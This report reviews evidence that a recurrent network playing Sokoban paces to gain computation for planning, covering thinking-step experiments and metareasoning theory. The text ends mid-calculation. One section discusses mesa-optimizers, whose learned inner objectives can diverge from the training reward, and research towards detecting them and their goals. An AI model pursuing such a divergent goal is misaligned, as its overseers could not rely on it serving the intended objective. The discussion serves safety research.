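# Pacing and stalling as evidence that an agent plans

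## The puzzle, the agent and the behaviour to be explained

Some game-playing neural networks make moves that do not advance the game. At the start of a puzzle, they walk in a circle or step back and forth, and only then begin to solve it. This pacing interests people who study planning because networks with certain designs keep computing as they walk, so the extra steps could give them time to work out a solution before making a move they cannot undo. The best-studied case is a small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes.

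Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, describe one such episode move by move. The level has four boxes, A to D, and four targets, a to d. The network first walks down to a square y, up to target c, down to a square z, back to y and then to z again, all without touching a box. It then solves the level by pushing A onto a, moving B and C into better positions, and pushing B, C and finally D onto their targets. When the researchers reran the level but made the network process the opening image six extra times before its first move, it went straight to A and played the same solution.

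This level is an illustration, chosen from the first ten that the network finished with a better score after the extra processing, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. The network stood on y twice, with every box in the same place both times, but it moved up towards c on the first visit and down to z on the second. Since the picture it received was the same, the difference came either from chance (networks of this kind can draw their moves at random from a set of probabilities) or from something that had changed inside the network.

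### Sokoban and its levels

The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and wins when every box stands on a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, but the player cannot pull boxes. If a wall or another box is directly behind the box being pushed, nothing moves.

That last rule makes the game hard, because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved again, and unless the corner is a target, the level is lost. *PACE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model commits to left, left, left, up without looking at the board between moves. It has miscounted the pushes, and the third one drives a box into a corner. A *locked level* is one that an earlier wrong push has made unsolvable. Many locks are harder to see than a box in a corner. A box on the wrong target, or on the right target too early, can block the only path for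 another box.

Unlike a push, a step that moves no box can always be undone, because the square the player has just left is empty. So before the first push, the player can walk anywhere within reach and lose only time.

Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means that, on boards of unlimited size, it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the board. The boards in these experiments are small, but the conventional search program that Garriga-Alonso and colleagues used to find the shortest solutions still took between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level.

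The levels come from Boxoban, a collection of computer-generated puzzles with four boxes on a 10 by 10 grid. The outer ring is always wall, leaving an 8 by 8 playing area. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) built the collection in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* and used trained networks to sort it by difficulty. The *unfiltered* levels come straight from the generator. For the *medium* set, the researchers trained a small network whose memory was reset at every step, and kept a new level only if that network failed all ten attempts at it. For the *hard* set, they trained a larger network on unfiltered and medium levels until it solved about 85% of levels, then kept 3,332 medium levels that it also failed in all ten attempts.

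"Difficult" here therefore means difficult for a network. The medium set consists of levels too hard for a network that cannot carry any calculation from one step to the next, so it is a natural place to look for the benefits of carrying some. The opening episode is from this set, and the network that played it had trained on 900,000 levels, all unfiltered.

### Learning from reward alone

Nobody showed this network a solved puzzle. It learned by reinforcement learning: an agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward after each step, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that its total reward grows. In the replication by Garriga-Alonso and colleagues the rewards are

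- −0.1 for every step (the *step penalty*),
- +1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing one off,
- +10 for finishing the level.

The training algorithm maximises the discounted return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, rather than the plain sum of rewards. Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, and γ, the *discount factor*, is 0.97, which shrinks a reward by 3% for each step of delay. A level solved in 30 steps, with no box ever taken off its target, brings 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points before discounting, but at the start a reward 30 steps ahead counts for only about 40% of its value. Each training episode also ends at a random point between 91 and 120 steps, whether or not the level is solved. Every idle step therefore loses the agent a tenth of a point, delays all later rewards, and uses up one of the episode's limited steps.

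During training, the network outputs a policy, which is a probability for each of the four moves, and an estimate of the return still to come. When an episode turns out better than estimated, the algorithm makes the moves the agent took more probable, and when it turns out worse, it makes them less probable. Training lasts 2 billion steps. The procedure doesn't instruct the agent to plan or reward it for planning. Pacing could still develop, because if aimless-looking steps at the start of an episode tend to precede better results than estimated, the algorithm will make those steps more probable, whatever the reason for the better results.

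Researchers call such an agent model-free because nobody gave it the rules of the game or a procedure for looking ahead. If the Sokoban network looks ahead, it must have learned to do so during training. A program like AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, is given the rules and a hand-written search routine that uses them.

Two other Sokoban agents of the same family are relevant to the evidence, though their conditions differ. One is the original agent of Guez and colleagues, and the other is from *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025).

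| | Guez and colleagues | Garriga-Alonso and colleagues | Bush and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step penalty | −0.01 | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| Time limit in steps | 120 | random, 91 to 120 | random, 115 to 120 |
| Training steps | about 1 billion | 2 billion | 250 million |

The important difference is the step penalty. It was ten times as large for the network in the opening episode as for the other two agents, yet that network still paced. The agent of Bush and colleagues also has a fifth action, staying put, whereas the pacing network has only the four moves and can stand still only by walking into something it cannot move.

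### Why a wasted step still buys computation

A feed-forward network calculates its move only from the current picture, so the same picture always produces the same probabilities. If it always takes its most probable move and returns to an earlier picture, it will repeat the same loop until time runs out. A *recurrent* network also has a *hidden state*, a set of numbers it carries from one step to the next. At each step, it uses the picture and the hidden state to update the hidden state, then chooses a move from the result. When the agent returns to a square, its hidden state may therefore differ even if the board is the same.

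The Sokoban network is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced. A ConvLSTM is a recurrent layer that keeps its hidden state in the shape of the board, with a stack of numbers for every square, and updates each square from its immediate neighbours. The DRC piles up several of these layers and runs the whole pile several times before it gives out a move. Each internal pass is a *tick*. In DRC(3,3), the version that paces, there are three layers and three ticks per step. With i for the encoded picture and s for the hidden state, one step is

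sₜ = f(f(f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ), iₜ),

where f is one pass through the three layers. The weights inside f are the same on every tick and at every step. Two further connections speed the traffic across the board: the top layer feeds back into the bottom one on the next tick, and each layer also receives a summary of its own previous output over the whole grid. The network has 1.29 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards.

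The network runs its three layers three times per step, once in each tick, so every step gets nine layers of sequential computation. Because this number is fixed, the network can do more computation before a push only by taking other steps first. If it pushes a box on its first step, it has run nine layers before that choice, compared with 54 if it walks for five steps and pushes on the sixth. The hidden state carries over between steps, so the sixth step can continue the computation begun in the fifth.

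Those five steps bring no new information either, because Sokoban shows the player the whole board from the start. In a game with hidden rooms, early wandering could be a way of looking around, but here an extra step mainly allows more computation.

Useful steps also give the network time to calculate. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent that refines a plan while it walks down a corridor. Similarly, a network that is far from its first box can calculate on the way there, so the puzzling cases are those where it takes steps that lead nowhere. A design that allows calculation to continue across steps does not guarantee that the continued calculation is useful, because the hidden state could just as well have settled by the second step and stopped changing.

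### Terms

A *stall* is any stretch of steps that does not advance the task. *Pacing* is a stall in which the agent moves around, for example by walking in a loop without touching a box. An agent can also stall by staying in place with *no-ops*, which are actions that leave the environment unchanged.

Whether a walk "advances the task" is partly a matter of judgement, so researchers count stalls using *cycles*, which a program can detect. A cycle is a sequence of environment steps that starts and ends in the same state, with the player and all the boxes back where they were. The opening episode contains at least two, from y round to y and from z back to z. Counting cycles misses some pacing, such as a pointless detour that never returns to an earlier square.

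The experimenter, not the agent, introduces a *thinking step*. The network receives the same observation again and updates its hidden state, but the environment does not carry out its chosen action. This gives the network the computation it would get from stalling, without the agent moving. Guez and colleagues got the same effect by overriding the first few actions with no-ops.

*Plan* and *search* are harder to define. A plan, here, is a sequence of future actions represented inside the agent. Search also involves generating several candidate plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. An agent could have a plan without searching, for instance if it had learned to read a standard route directly from the board. Bush and colleagues use a definition of planning that falls between the two, or close to search. They require that an agent form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences,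 and let them influence what it does.

### The hypothesis and what hangs on it

The hypothesis is that the agent stalls to gain computation for planning. This can mean that training strengthened the stalls because the added computation led to better play, without implying that the agent intends to gain it.

The hypothesis makes three claims that could fail separately. The first is that extra computation improves the agent's play. The second is that the agent stalls because of this improvement, and not, for example, because the network alternates between two equally good routes or because random habits from early training persist. The third is that the extra computation is planning. If the hidden state starts out blank, the network might need a few steps to encode the board, and an agent that waited for this would benefit from the pause without planning.

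Researchers disagree about how much behaviour can show about whether an agent plans. Guez and colleagues took what they called a behaviourist approach, under which an agent shows signs of planning if it generalises well, learns from little data and benefits from extra thinking time, whatever its inner workings. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) takes the opposite approach to a related concept, the optimizer. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possibilities, such as plans, for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in but is not an optimizer under this definition, because it does no such search and was itself optimized by a person.

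Hubinger and colleagues are concerned with networks that become optimizers through training. Training is itself an optimization, a search for network weights that do well on a reward or a loss. If the resulting network also runs a search of its own, they call it a *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" being Greek for "below", in contrast to "meta"). Nobody writes down the objective of this inner search. Training only ensures that the objective led to good results on the training examples, so it can differ from the reward elsewhere. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a blue door. An agent that seeks red things would then pursue them with the skill it had acquired for finding doors. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that any flexible model trained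 by gradient descent could end up this way, including one trained to predict the next word.

The Sokoban network attracts attention because it might be a mesa-optimizer small enough to analyse in detail. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Pacing Outside the Box*, present their study of its pacing as an early step towards detecting mesa-optimizers automatically and learning their goals. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, go further and argue from an analysis of its weights that the network is a mesa-optimizer. By the definition of Hubinger and colleagues, that is a much stronger claim than that the network plans, because it also requires search and an internal objective. They add that they are unsure whether search is either necessary or sufficient for the coherent goals that worry them. Pacing bears on the weaker claim, that the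 network plans. It can suggest that a network uses time to compute something that improves its later moves, but other evidence has to show what the network computes.

To test the hypothesis, researchers can give the agent thinking steps without a penalty and see whether it plays better, or calculate when a pause would gain more reward than it loses. They can count the agent's cycles, replace them with thinking steps, and change the penalty for each step. They can also read the hidden state during a stall to see whether a plan improves there. They also have to rule out more mundane causes of early idling. Outside Sokoban, some networks learn explicitly how long to compute, some agents can choose to think instead of move, and language models can write extra text before they answer. These systems can be compared with a network that can only move.

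## Testing whether free thinking time helps the agent

Stalling can help an agent only if its network plays better after computing for longer. Researchers can test this by imposing n thinking steps at the start of a level, letting the agent play normally from the resulting hidden state, and comparing its performance with that at n = 0. The weights and the picture stay the same, so if the agent solves more levels, the extra passes through the network must be responsible.

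Guez and colleagues introduced the test in 2019. They forced agents to begin each episode with up to 10 no-ops, and ran five networks on the same 5,000 medium levels. With the pause, the DRC networks solved about 5 percentage points more levels. The same pause did not improve the results of an LSTM, a recurrent network whose hidden state is a list of numbers with no board-shaped layout.

The LSTM also carries its hidden state from step to step, so doing that is evidently not enough to benefit from extra thinking time. The network must also have learned a computation that makes progress when repeated. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because flat LSTMs were poor at Sokoban anyway. After a billion training steps, one with three layers and three ticks solved 74% of unfiltered levels, while DRC(3,3) solved 99%.

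The test was part of Guez and colleagues' behaviourist approach to planning. Many definitions of planning require an agent to look ahead explicitly, using a model of its environment. They question this by considering a network that has learned from examples to imitate such a planner almost perfectly. If the network has the same foresight, it seems odd to deny that it plans just because it works differently inside. DRC(3,3) also did well on their other two signs of planning, generalising to new situations and learning from little data. After it trained on levels with four boxes, its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When it trained on only 10,000 levels, it did 6.5% worse on new levels than on the ones it had practised. The gap was 33.5% for DRC(1,1), a smaller version with one layer and one tick.

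A network that had learned very good rules of thumb might pass those two tests. It would have more trouble passing the test of thinking time, because a fixed rule for turning a picture into a move gives the same answer no matter how many times the network applies it.

### Gains and losses at six steps

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues repeated the experiment on all 50,000 medium validation levels, with between 0 and 16 thinking steps. Their DRC(3,3) solved 76.6% of the levels with no thinking steps and a peak of 81.3% with six. This gain of 4.7 points is close to the 4.5 points they report for the original agent. A later study of the same network by Taufeeque and colleagues attributes the 4.7-point gain to ten thinking steps, but the original measurements put the peak at six. The second billion steps of training raised the network's success on medium levels from 70.4% to 76.6%, so the gain from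 six thinking steps at the start of a level is about three quarters as large as the gain from that training.

The net figure combines gains and losses. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compared each level's outcome at six thinking steps with its outcome at none:

| Outcome at six thinking steps | Share of all levels |
|---|---|
| Solved, but unsolved without them | 6.87% |
| Unsolved, but solved without them | 2.23% |
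| Solved both times, with a better return | 18.98% |
| Solved both times, with the same return | 50.16% |
| Solved both times, with a worse return | 5.26% |
| Unsolved both times, with the same or a better return | 15.14% |
| Unsolved both times, with a worse return | 1.36% |

Without thinking steps, the network failed on about 23.4% of levels. With the extra steps, it solved nearly three in ten of those but failed on about 3% of the levels it had solved before. Some of these changes may be noise. If the network draws its moves at random, a level can switch between solved and unsolved in two otherwise identical runs. But noise alone would switch about as many levels in each direction, and three times as many switched to solved as to unsolved.

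Half of the levels had exactly the same return with and without the thinking steps, so those steps must not have been penalized. If each had carried the usual 0.1-point penalty, six of them would have lowered the return by 0.6 on every level where the agent's solution didn't change.

The 18.98% of levels with a better return are weaker evidence of better play than the rescued levels. The network solved them in fewer steps after the pause, but its solutions weren't necessarily better. In the episode described at the start of this report, which belongs to this group, the network pushed the boxes the same way both times and saved steps only because it no longer paced first.

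### Which levels the extra steps rescue

In one rescued level, the network opens by moving box C a single square rightwards if it gets no thinking steps. Only after that does it return for A and place it, and by then it has no way left of getting box B to target b. It puts C and D on their targets and then mostly stands still. After six thinking steps, it pushes A first and solves the level.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suspect that this pattern is common. They hypothesize that the network sometimes finds a quick solution for some of the boxes and carries it out at once, which puts boxes on the wrong targets. Because each step reduces the reward, an agent that acts quickly and occasionally makes a level unsolvable may still earn more on average than one that always hesitates.

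If they are right, the pause should make the network slower to place its first boxes on the levels that it solves with six thinking steps but not with none. To check, they recorded the average step at which the first, second, third and fourth box reached a target. On those levels, the first three boxes arrived later after the pause and the fourth arrived sooner. Averaged over all levels, every box arrived sooner. So the pause delays the first boxes on the levels that the network had failed through haste, but it does not slow the agent in general. DRC(1,1) shows the same pattern.

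The delay for the first three boxes fits the greedy reading well, but the result for the fourth is hard to interpret. By definition, the network failed on all these levels without thinking steps, so it never had all four boxes on targets at once, and there is no normal finishing time to compare the fourth box with.

The difficulty of the rescued levels also helps show who gains from thinking time. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues measured difficulty in two ways, by the length of a level's shortest solution and by the number of positions their search program, A\*, had to examine to find it. A\* examines positions one at a time, always choosing the one with the lowest total of steps so far and estimated steps to go. They estimated the steps to go by adding up the grid distances from each box to its nearest target.

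The researchers sorted the levels by the fewest thinking steps the network needed to solve them. On average, the shortest solution was longer for levels that needed more thinking steps. The number of positions A\* expanded had only a weak, noisy relation to the thinking steps needed. The researchers think this is because that number depends on the estimate A\* uses, and the network probably relies on different shortcuts, whereas the length of the shortest solution is the same for any method.

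The way the network computes may be another reason. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its weights extend a planned route by only a few squares per tick, so a long route needs more ticks. A\* uses extra search steps for every side branch it examines, but a network that updates all squares at once may be able to follow several branches in the same tick. If so, longer routes would slow the network much more than extra branches would.

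The relation with length is suggestive, but the sorting method could produce some of it even if thinking had no effect. Each level had nine chances to be solved, one for each number of steps tested. If the outcome varies a little from run to run, harder levels will tend to need more tries before their first success, and so will land in later groups. DRC(1,1) also gains from thinking steps, but the levels it solves with more steps are not longer on average.

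### How the gain changes during training

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also ran the test on versions of the network saved during training, and measured the gain as the success rate with eight thinking steps minus the rate with none. The gain on medium levels was already large after 70 million steps, or 3.5% of training. After that, the gain grew on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones.

The researchers offer two reasons for the decline, and both may apply. As the network's rules of thumb improve, medium levels become easier for it and require less computation. The network may also learn when to pace, which already gives it some of the time it needs, so an imposed pause helps less.

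A simpler reason for the shrinking gain is that the network had fewer failures left to fix. It failed on about 52% of medium levels after 100 million training steps and on 23% at the end. If thinking steps had fixed the same share of failures throughout, the gain in percentage points would have fallen by more than half. On hard levels, the trained network still failed 57% of the time, so thinking steps had far more room to help. The shrinking gain is therefore compatible with the network having learned to take its own time, but it isn't much evidence that it did.

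If the researchers are right about pacing, the gain from an imposed pause is also a poor measure of how much a network depends on extra time. An agent that already stalled exactly when it needed to would gain nothing from the pause, though it might use more computation than any other agent.

Bush and colleagues followed early training more closely in their own DRC(3,3), saving the network every million steps for the first 50 million. For each saved version, they counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels it solved when they held it still for its first five steps. The gain became reliable only once a probe could read the agent's future moves from its hidden state with reasonable accuracy. This agent's step penalty was a tenth of the one in the replication, so the benefit of extra time does not depend on one particular penalty.

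### Other networks and larger boards

Bush and colleagues' fully trained agent also solved more levels when they gave it up to five thinking steps, both on 1,000 medium levels and on 1,000 hard ones. The trained agent always takes its most probable move, so random move choices can't explain the difference.

They then tested two other networks, each after 100 million training steps. Both run nine layers per step, like DRC(3,3), but DRC(9,1) runs nine separate layers once each, while DRC(1,9) runs a single layer nine times.

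| Network | Unseen unfiltered levels solved | Extra medium levels solved after five thinking steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(9,1) | 94.2% | 5.3% |
| DRC(1,9) | 84.9% | 0.8% |

Bush and colleagues count both gains as behavioural evidence of planning. This is generous for DRC(1,9), whose 0.8% gain would be eight levels in a set of 1,000. Its gain may be smaller because it already repeats its one layer nine times before it makes a move, so another 45 repetitions have little left to improve. It is also the weaker player and may not have learned anything worth repeating. With only one network of each shape, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

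Anokhin and colleagues (2026) trained Sokoban agents in matched pairs rather than adding time to a trained agent. One agent in each pair carried its hidden state from step to step and the other did not, but both used about the same amount of computation per step. The recurrent agents earned higher returns at every computation budget. They did best with two to four layers, while the others were still improving at 16 layers under the largest budget. Computation carried over from earlier steps can apparently substitute for depth within a step.

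Part of the advantage might have come from the LSTM's built-in memory, which is of little use to a network that starts afresh at every step. So the researchers repeated the comparison with a simpler layer, where the recurrent and non-recurrent versions differed only by one connection from the previous step's output. The recurrent version again needed fewer layers. This result, obtained without an artificial pause, supports the idea that useful work accumulates over ordinary steps. But the experiment can't show how much of that work an agent does while it stalls.

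Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also tested their network on published puzzle collections with boards of various sizes, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. They gave it from 2 to 128 thinking steps, doubling the number each time. On a collection made for children, the network solved 86.9% of the levels without thinking steps and 93.4% with two. On another, called Simple Sokoban, its success rate rose from 55.7% to 62.3% with 16 steps, the best result. The extra steps did not help on several collections, in some cases because the network could not solve any levels however many steps it had.

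On XSokoban, a collection of 40 difficult levels, the network solved one level without thinking steps and a second only when it had 128, or 384 ticks, before its first move. That pause is more than twenty times as long as the one that worked best on medium levels, so at least in this case, the network was still computing something useful long after extra time usually stops helping.

These results are less solid than those on medium levels. Most collections have 40 to 60 levels, so one level is worth about two percentage points. The researchers also report the best result among all the pauses they tried, and the best of eight attempts will usually beat the first even when the differences are due to luck.

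### How the test can mislead

Extra thinking steps can hurt performance. In one of the larger levels, the network succeeds with 0 to 16 thinking steps and fails with 32 or more. In a medium level that it solves either way, six thinking steps make it choose a worse order. Without them, it pushes C partway, places A and B, and finishes C on its way back. With them, it starts with B and then has to walk back for A.

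*End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2022) uses the term *overthinking* for this kind of problem, in which a recurrent network's answers get worse when it runs for too many iterations. This matters here because Guez and colleagues took the gain from no-ops as a sign that their networks had learned a scalable strategy, one that refines its answer through a series of identical steps. Ideally, such a strategy would settle on a good answer and keep it however long it ran, which a network that overthinks fails to do.

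Studies of maze-solving networks raise a similar doubt. Some recurrent networks trained on easy mazes can solve harder ones, and earlier researchers supposed that they had learned an iterative algorithm that converges to the solution. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, found that training on more varied mazes fixed some of the networks' failures but did not make them better at harder mazes. They conclude that such networks can also learn the wrong goal from their training examples, and suggest studying how the networks' internal state changes from one iteration to the next.

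The Sokoban network was not trained on long runs of identical images, so its hidden state may drift into states that were rare in training. A researcher who tried only a 32-step pause on the level above would conclude that extra time does not help the network, so it is safer to test a range of pauses.

More time also can't fix every kind of failure. After six steps, the network still failed on 18.7% of medium levels. Some failures seem to come from a limit on how long a plan it can hold together. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues built levels where the agent must push boxes through a series of zigzag lanes. The network solved these levels on boards up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on every larger one, where it pushed the boxes through only some of the lanes. Taufeeque and colleagues got the same network to solve a 40 by 40 level by multiplying the weights that extend its planned routes by 1.4,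 which kept longer routes stable. If a plan fades as it grows, running the network for longer may not help.

The test can also miss planning. For comparison, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained a ResNet, a feed-forward network with more than twice as many parameters as the DRC. It carries no hidden state between steps, so thinking steps cannot help it, yet a probe could read its future box moves about as well as those of DRC(3,3). If the ResNet plans, it does so entirely within a single step.

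The ResNet results are also a reason not to exaggerate the benefit of extra time. The DRC solves 42.8% of hard levels and the ResNet 26.2%. But when the researchers compared saved versions of the two networks that did equally well on unfiltered levels, those versions also did about equally well on medium and hard levels. The DRC is the better player overall, but its ability to carry a computation across steps does not seem to help it more on hard puzzles than on easy ones.

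Lastly, the experimenter, not the agent, decides on the pause. A gain supports the first claim of the stalling hypothesis, but it can't show that the extra computation is planning or that the agent stalls to get it. An agent that benefits from a pause may never take one on its own. Pausing could have lost too much reward during training, or the agent might have paused too rarely for the training algorithm to reinforce it.

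## Working out when a pause is worth its cost

The thinking steps in those experiments carried no penalty, whereas an agent that stalls to compute more incurs step penalties and delay. Researchers have studied this trade-off since the 1960s, mostly for programs that search explicitly. Their theory gives a rule for when an agent should keep thinking, so it predicts what purposeful stalling should look like.

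### The value of computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out the modern version in 1991. They treated each piece of thinking as an action that changes nothing in the world and has a cost, but may improve the agent's next real choice. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of the *value of computation*: the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs a computation and then continues in the best way, minus the cost of the computing. The agent should stop thinking and act when no computation has a positive value.

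Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, express this as a formula. Let μᵢ be the expected worth of action i, given everything the agent has computed so far. An agent that acts now takes the action with the highest μᵢ. An agent that first runs N computations, each at a cost c, can expect

E[maxᵢ μᵢ after N computations − cN],

where E is the average over everything the computations might show. For a single further computation, the gain over acting now is

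E[maxᵢ μᵢ afterwards] − maxᵢ μᵢ now − c.

Suppose a Sokoban agent expects 7 points if it pushes box A first and 6 if it pushes box B first, and it loses 0.1 points if it pauses to examine the push of B more closely. If the examination will show that B is worth either 4 or 8, with equal odds, the agent will push A half the time and B the other half. This raises its expected score from 7 to 7.5 before subtracting the 0.1, so pausing gains it 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 points on average. If the examination will show that B is worth either 5.5 or 6.5, the agent will push A in both cases, so pausing only loses it 0.1 points.

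An agent's current estimate of an action's value is already the average of the estimates it might reach by thinking longer, so more thinking doesn't raise that estimate on average. Thinking helps only when it leads the agent to switch to a different action. Uncertainty alone is therefore no reason to pause. A pause is worthwhile only if a switch is likely enough, and the improvement from it large enough, to outweigh what the agent loses by pausing.

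The one-step formula tends to stop too early, because an agent may need several computations to change its choice. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy computes whenever the formula favors computing, but the best policy can also compute when the formula favors stopping. In Sokoban, one extra step of planning might not reveal that a box will block the route, while six might, so an agent that judged each step by itself would never begin the pause.

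Hay and colleagues also prove that the best policy runs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by c. In the example above, knowing B's true value is worth 0.5 points, so at 0.1 per computation the agent should average at most five. Even the best policy occasionally computes for much longer when the evidence for two options keeps cancelling out, so a rare long stall doesn't by itself show that something has gone wrong.

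### Planners that can stand still

The clearest parallel to a stalling agent comes from real-time search, in which a program plans its next move while it carries out the current one. In *Metareasoning in Real-Time Heuristic Search*, O'Ceallaigh and Ruml (2015) studied domains where the program can also take an *identity action*, which leaves it in the same state while the search continues. They measured the total time from the start of the first search to arrival at the goal, which includes time spent both thinking and moving.

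Their rule is to take the identity action if and only if

B > t,

where t is how long the identity action lasts and B is the time the extra search can be expected to save. To estimate B, they compare the action α that currently seems quickest with a rival β. If further search changes the estimated times to x_α and x_β, the benefit is zero when α is still at least as quick, and x_α − x_β when β has overtaken it. B is the average of this benefit over the program's beliefs about where the two estimates will end up. It is the value of computation again, in units of time.

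O'Ceallaigh and Ruml tested the rule on four small maps that they built to reward different habits. In the table, the program that never pauses is the one they extended with the rule. A\* searches all the way to the goal before it moves. Every program's opening search counts as one pause.

| Map | A\* | Never pauses | Follows the rule | Pauses under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested dead ends | 166 | 5,322 | 970 | 255 |
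| One long wall | 102 | 717 | 101 | 31 |
| Small scattered obstacles | 29,578 | 2,997 | 2,997 | 1 |
| Winding corridor with a quicker way round | 177 | 638 | 161 | 6 |

The rule produced hundreds of pauses where the obvious route was a trap, and none except the opening search where obstacles were easy to escape. On the corridor map, six pauses cut the total time by three quarters. The gains were smaller on larger problems. The rule gave a clear advantage on the 15-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order, and a slight one on a video-game map when there was little time to search during each move. In a platform game, the program did no better with the rule than without it.

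The rule's estimate of B is rough. O'Ceallaigh and Ruml assume that each future estimate follows a bell curve around the present one, and they call the fit "remarkably poor". Their printed formula also makes the curve narrower the further the extra search will reach. This seems backwards, because an estimate can change most when the search reaches the goal, and can't change at all without more search. Ruml and other colleagues reversed the formula two years later. The benchmarks are therefore better evidence for pausing selectively than for this way of deciding when to pause.

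A program still has to weigh the time a pause takes against its likely benefit. An earlier program, Ms. A\*, paused whenever another action might turn out to be better, without accounting for how long the search would take or what it was likely to change. O'Ceallaigh and Ruml found that it sometimes paused for no benefit.

### Taking the slow way to gain time

Many environments have no identity action, meaning an action that leaves the state unchanged. A driver on a motorway can't stop to read a map, but can slow down before the exit. *Planning Time to Think* (Cserna, Ruml and Frank, 2017) uses this example to show that a planner should sometimes prefer the slower of two actions that lead to the same state.

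Conventional planners never pause to think, because when they find two routes to a state, they keep only the faster one. That is right if planning ends before the agent moves. But an agent that plans as it moves has more time to plan on the slower route, so it arrives with a better idea of what to do next. Cserna and colleagues' program, Slo'RTS, therefore estimates the value of an action from the choice that will follow it. It considers what it might have learned by then and averages the time of the best next action over those possibilities. Longer actions leave more time for the estimates to change.

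The program first had to choose between a fast and a slow action, after which it would choose between two options, α and β. It took the fast action when it was already confident about both options, and also when both were uncertain but so similar that the choice hardly mattered. It took the slow action when α was well understood and β had a chance of being much better. The value of computation predicts these choices, because only in the last case could more thinking lead to a much better decision.

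They then tested Slo'RTS on grid maps that imitate a motorway, with junctions the agent could not return to after passing them. Slo'RTS slowed down before the junctions and reached the goal sooner than a conventional real-time planner. The maps were simple and designed to contain the kind of decision the program handles well.

Pacing in Sokoban fits this description closely. When an agent without a no-op walks in a loop, it uses extra steps to end up on the square where it started.

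### Acting before the plan is ready

Waiting has its own risks when time is short. *Metareasoning for Interleaved Planning and Execution* (Elboher, Shperberg and colleagues, 2021) describes a traveller who must reach an airport terminal within 30 minutes. The train leaves in six minutes, but working out the rest of the train plan takes seven, so a traveller who finishes the plan before leaving will miss the train. But taking the lift down to the street before calling a taxi rules out the taxi, because the lift has no phone reception.

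The best policy is to spend one minute on the taxi plan. The traveller has a 0.25 probability of finding out in that minute that the taxi will arrive in time. Otherwise, the traveller should take the lift and continue planning the train journey on the way, which works with a probability of 0.8. The overall chance of success is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85.

Starting to act gives the agent more time to think here, but it also rules out every plan that begins differently. Elboher and colleagues prove that if the deadlines are known, there is always a best policy that is "lazy", meaning that it delays each real action as long as it can without being late. In their simulations using data from the 15-puzzle, with 50 partial plans to choose from, one method found a solution in time with a probability of 0.18 when it had to finish planning before it moved. The probability rose to 0.78 when it could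 also act at the point where further waiting would have made a plan late.

Coles, Karpas and colleagues (2025), in *Concurrent Planning and Execution Using Dispatch-Dependent Values*, built a complete planner for such problems. It ranks its partial plans in two ways and alternates between the rankings when choosing which plan to extend. One ranking favours plans that seem close to the goal. The other favours plans that would have the best chance of finishing on time if the agent had already begun them, which helps the planner find out whether an early action is safe. An earlier version sometimes committed to actions that looked promising only because it had barely explored what followed. Coles and colleagues call these actions "poisoned chalices". A quick Sokoban push that blocks another box has the same fault.

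They tested the new planner on simulated factory robots that had to meet delivery deadlines, using 100 scenarios at each of eight computing speeds. The table compares the new planner, at the middle of the three settings they tried, with the better of two versions of a planner that never acts before it has a complete plan.

| Robots | Solved by waiting for a complete plan | Solved by the new planner |
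|---|---|---|
| 1 | 591 of 800 | 593 of 800 |
| 2 | 108 of 800 | 267 of 800 |
| 3 | 24 of 800 | 112 of 800 |

Acting early helped most where planning was hardest. With one robot, results varied widely with search speed, which the totals don't show. At 50 search steps per second, the planner that waited solved 85 scenarios and the new planner solved 30.

Time pressure works differently in Sokoban. A 30-step solution uses only a quarter of the 120-step limit, so the agent is rarely about to run out of time, but every step carries a penalty. The agent should therefore act as soon as the benefit of further thinking is smaller than the penalty for the extra steps, rather than wait until the last possible moment.

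### The break-even point in Sokoban

The formula of Hay and colleagues used a fixed loss for each step of computing. With discounting, the loss varies because delay also shrinks the later rewards. Horvitz and colleagues (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, note that one can subtract the loss from the benefit of computing when the two are additive. Discounting makes them non-additive, so the break-even point needs its own calculation.

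This example uses a level with a 30-step solution, the median length for the training levels, and a pause of six steps before the first useful move. It assumes that a failed attempt runs to the 120-step limit and ignores the bonuses for individual boxes. The agent then receives −0.1 per step and +10 for finishing, which gives the following returns.

| | Solved in 30 steps | Solved in 36 steps | Not solved |
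|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 7.00 | 6.40 | −12.00 |
| Discount factor 0.97 | 2.14 | 1.22 | −3.25 |

Let p be the chance of solving the level without the pause and q the chance with it. Without discounting, the pause pays if

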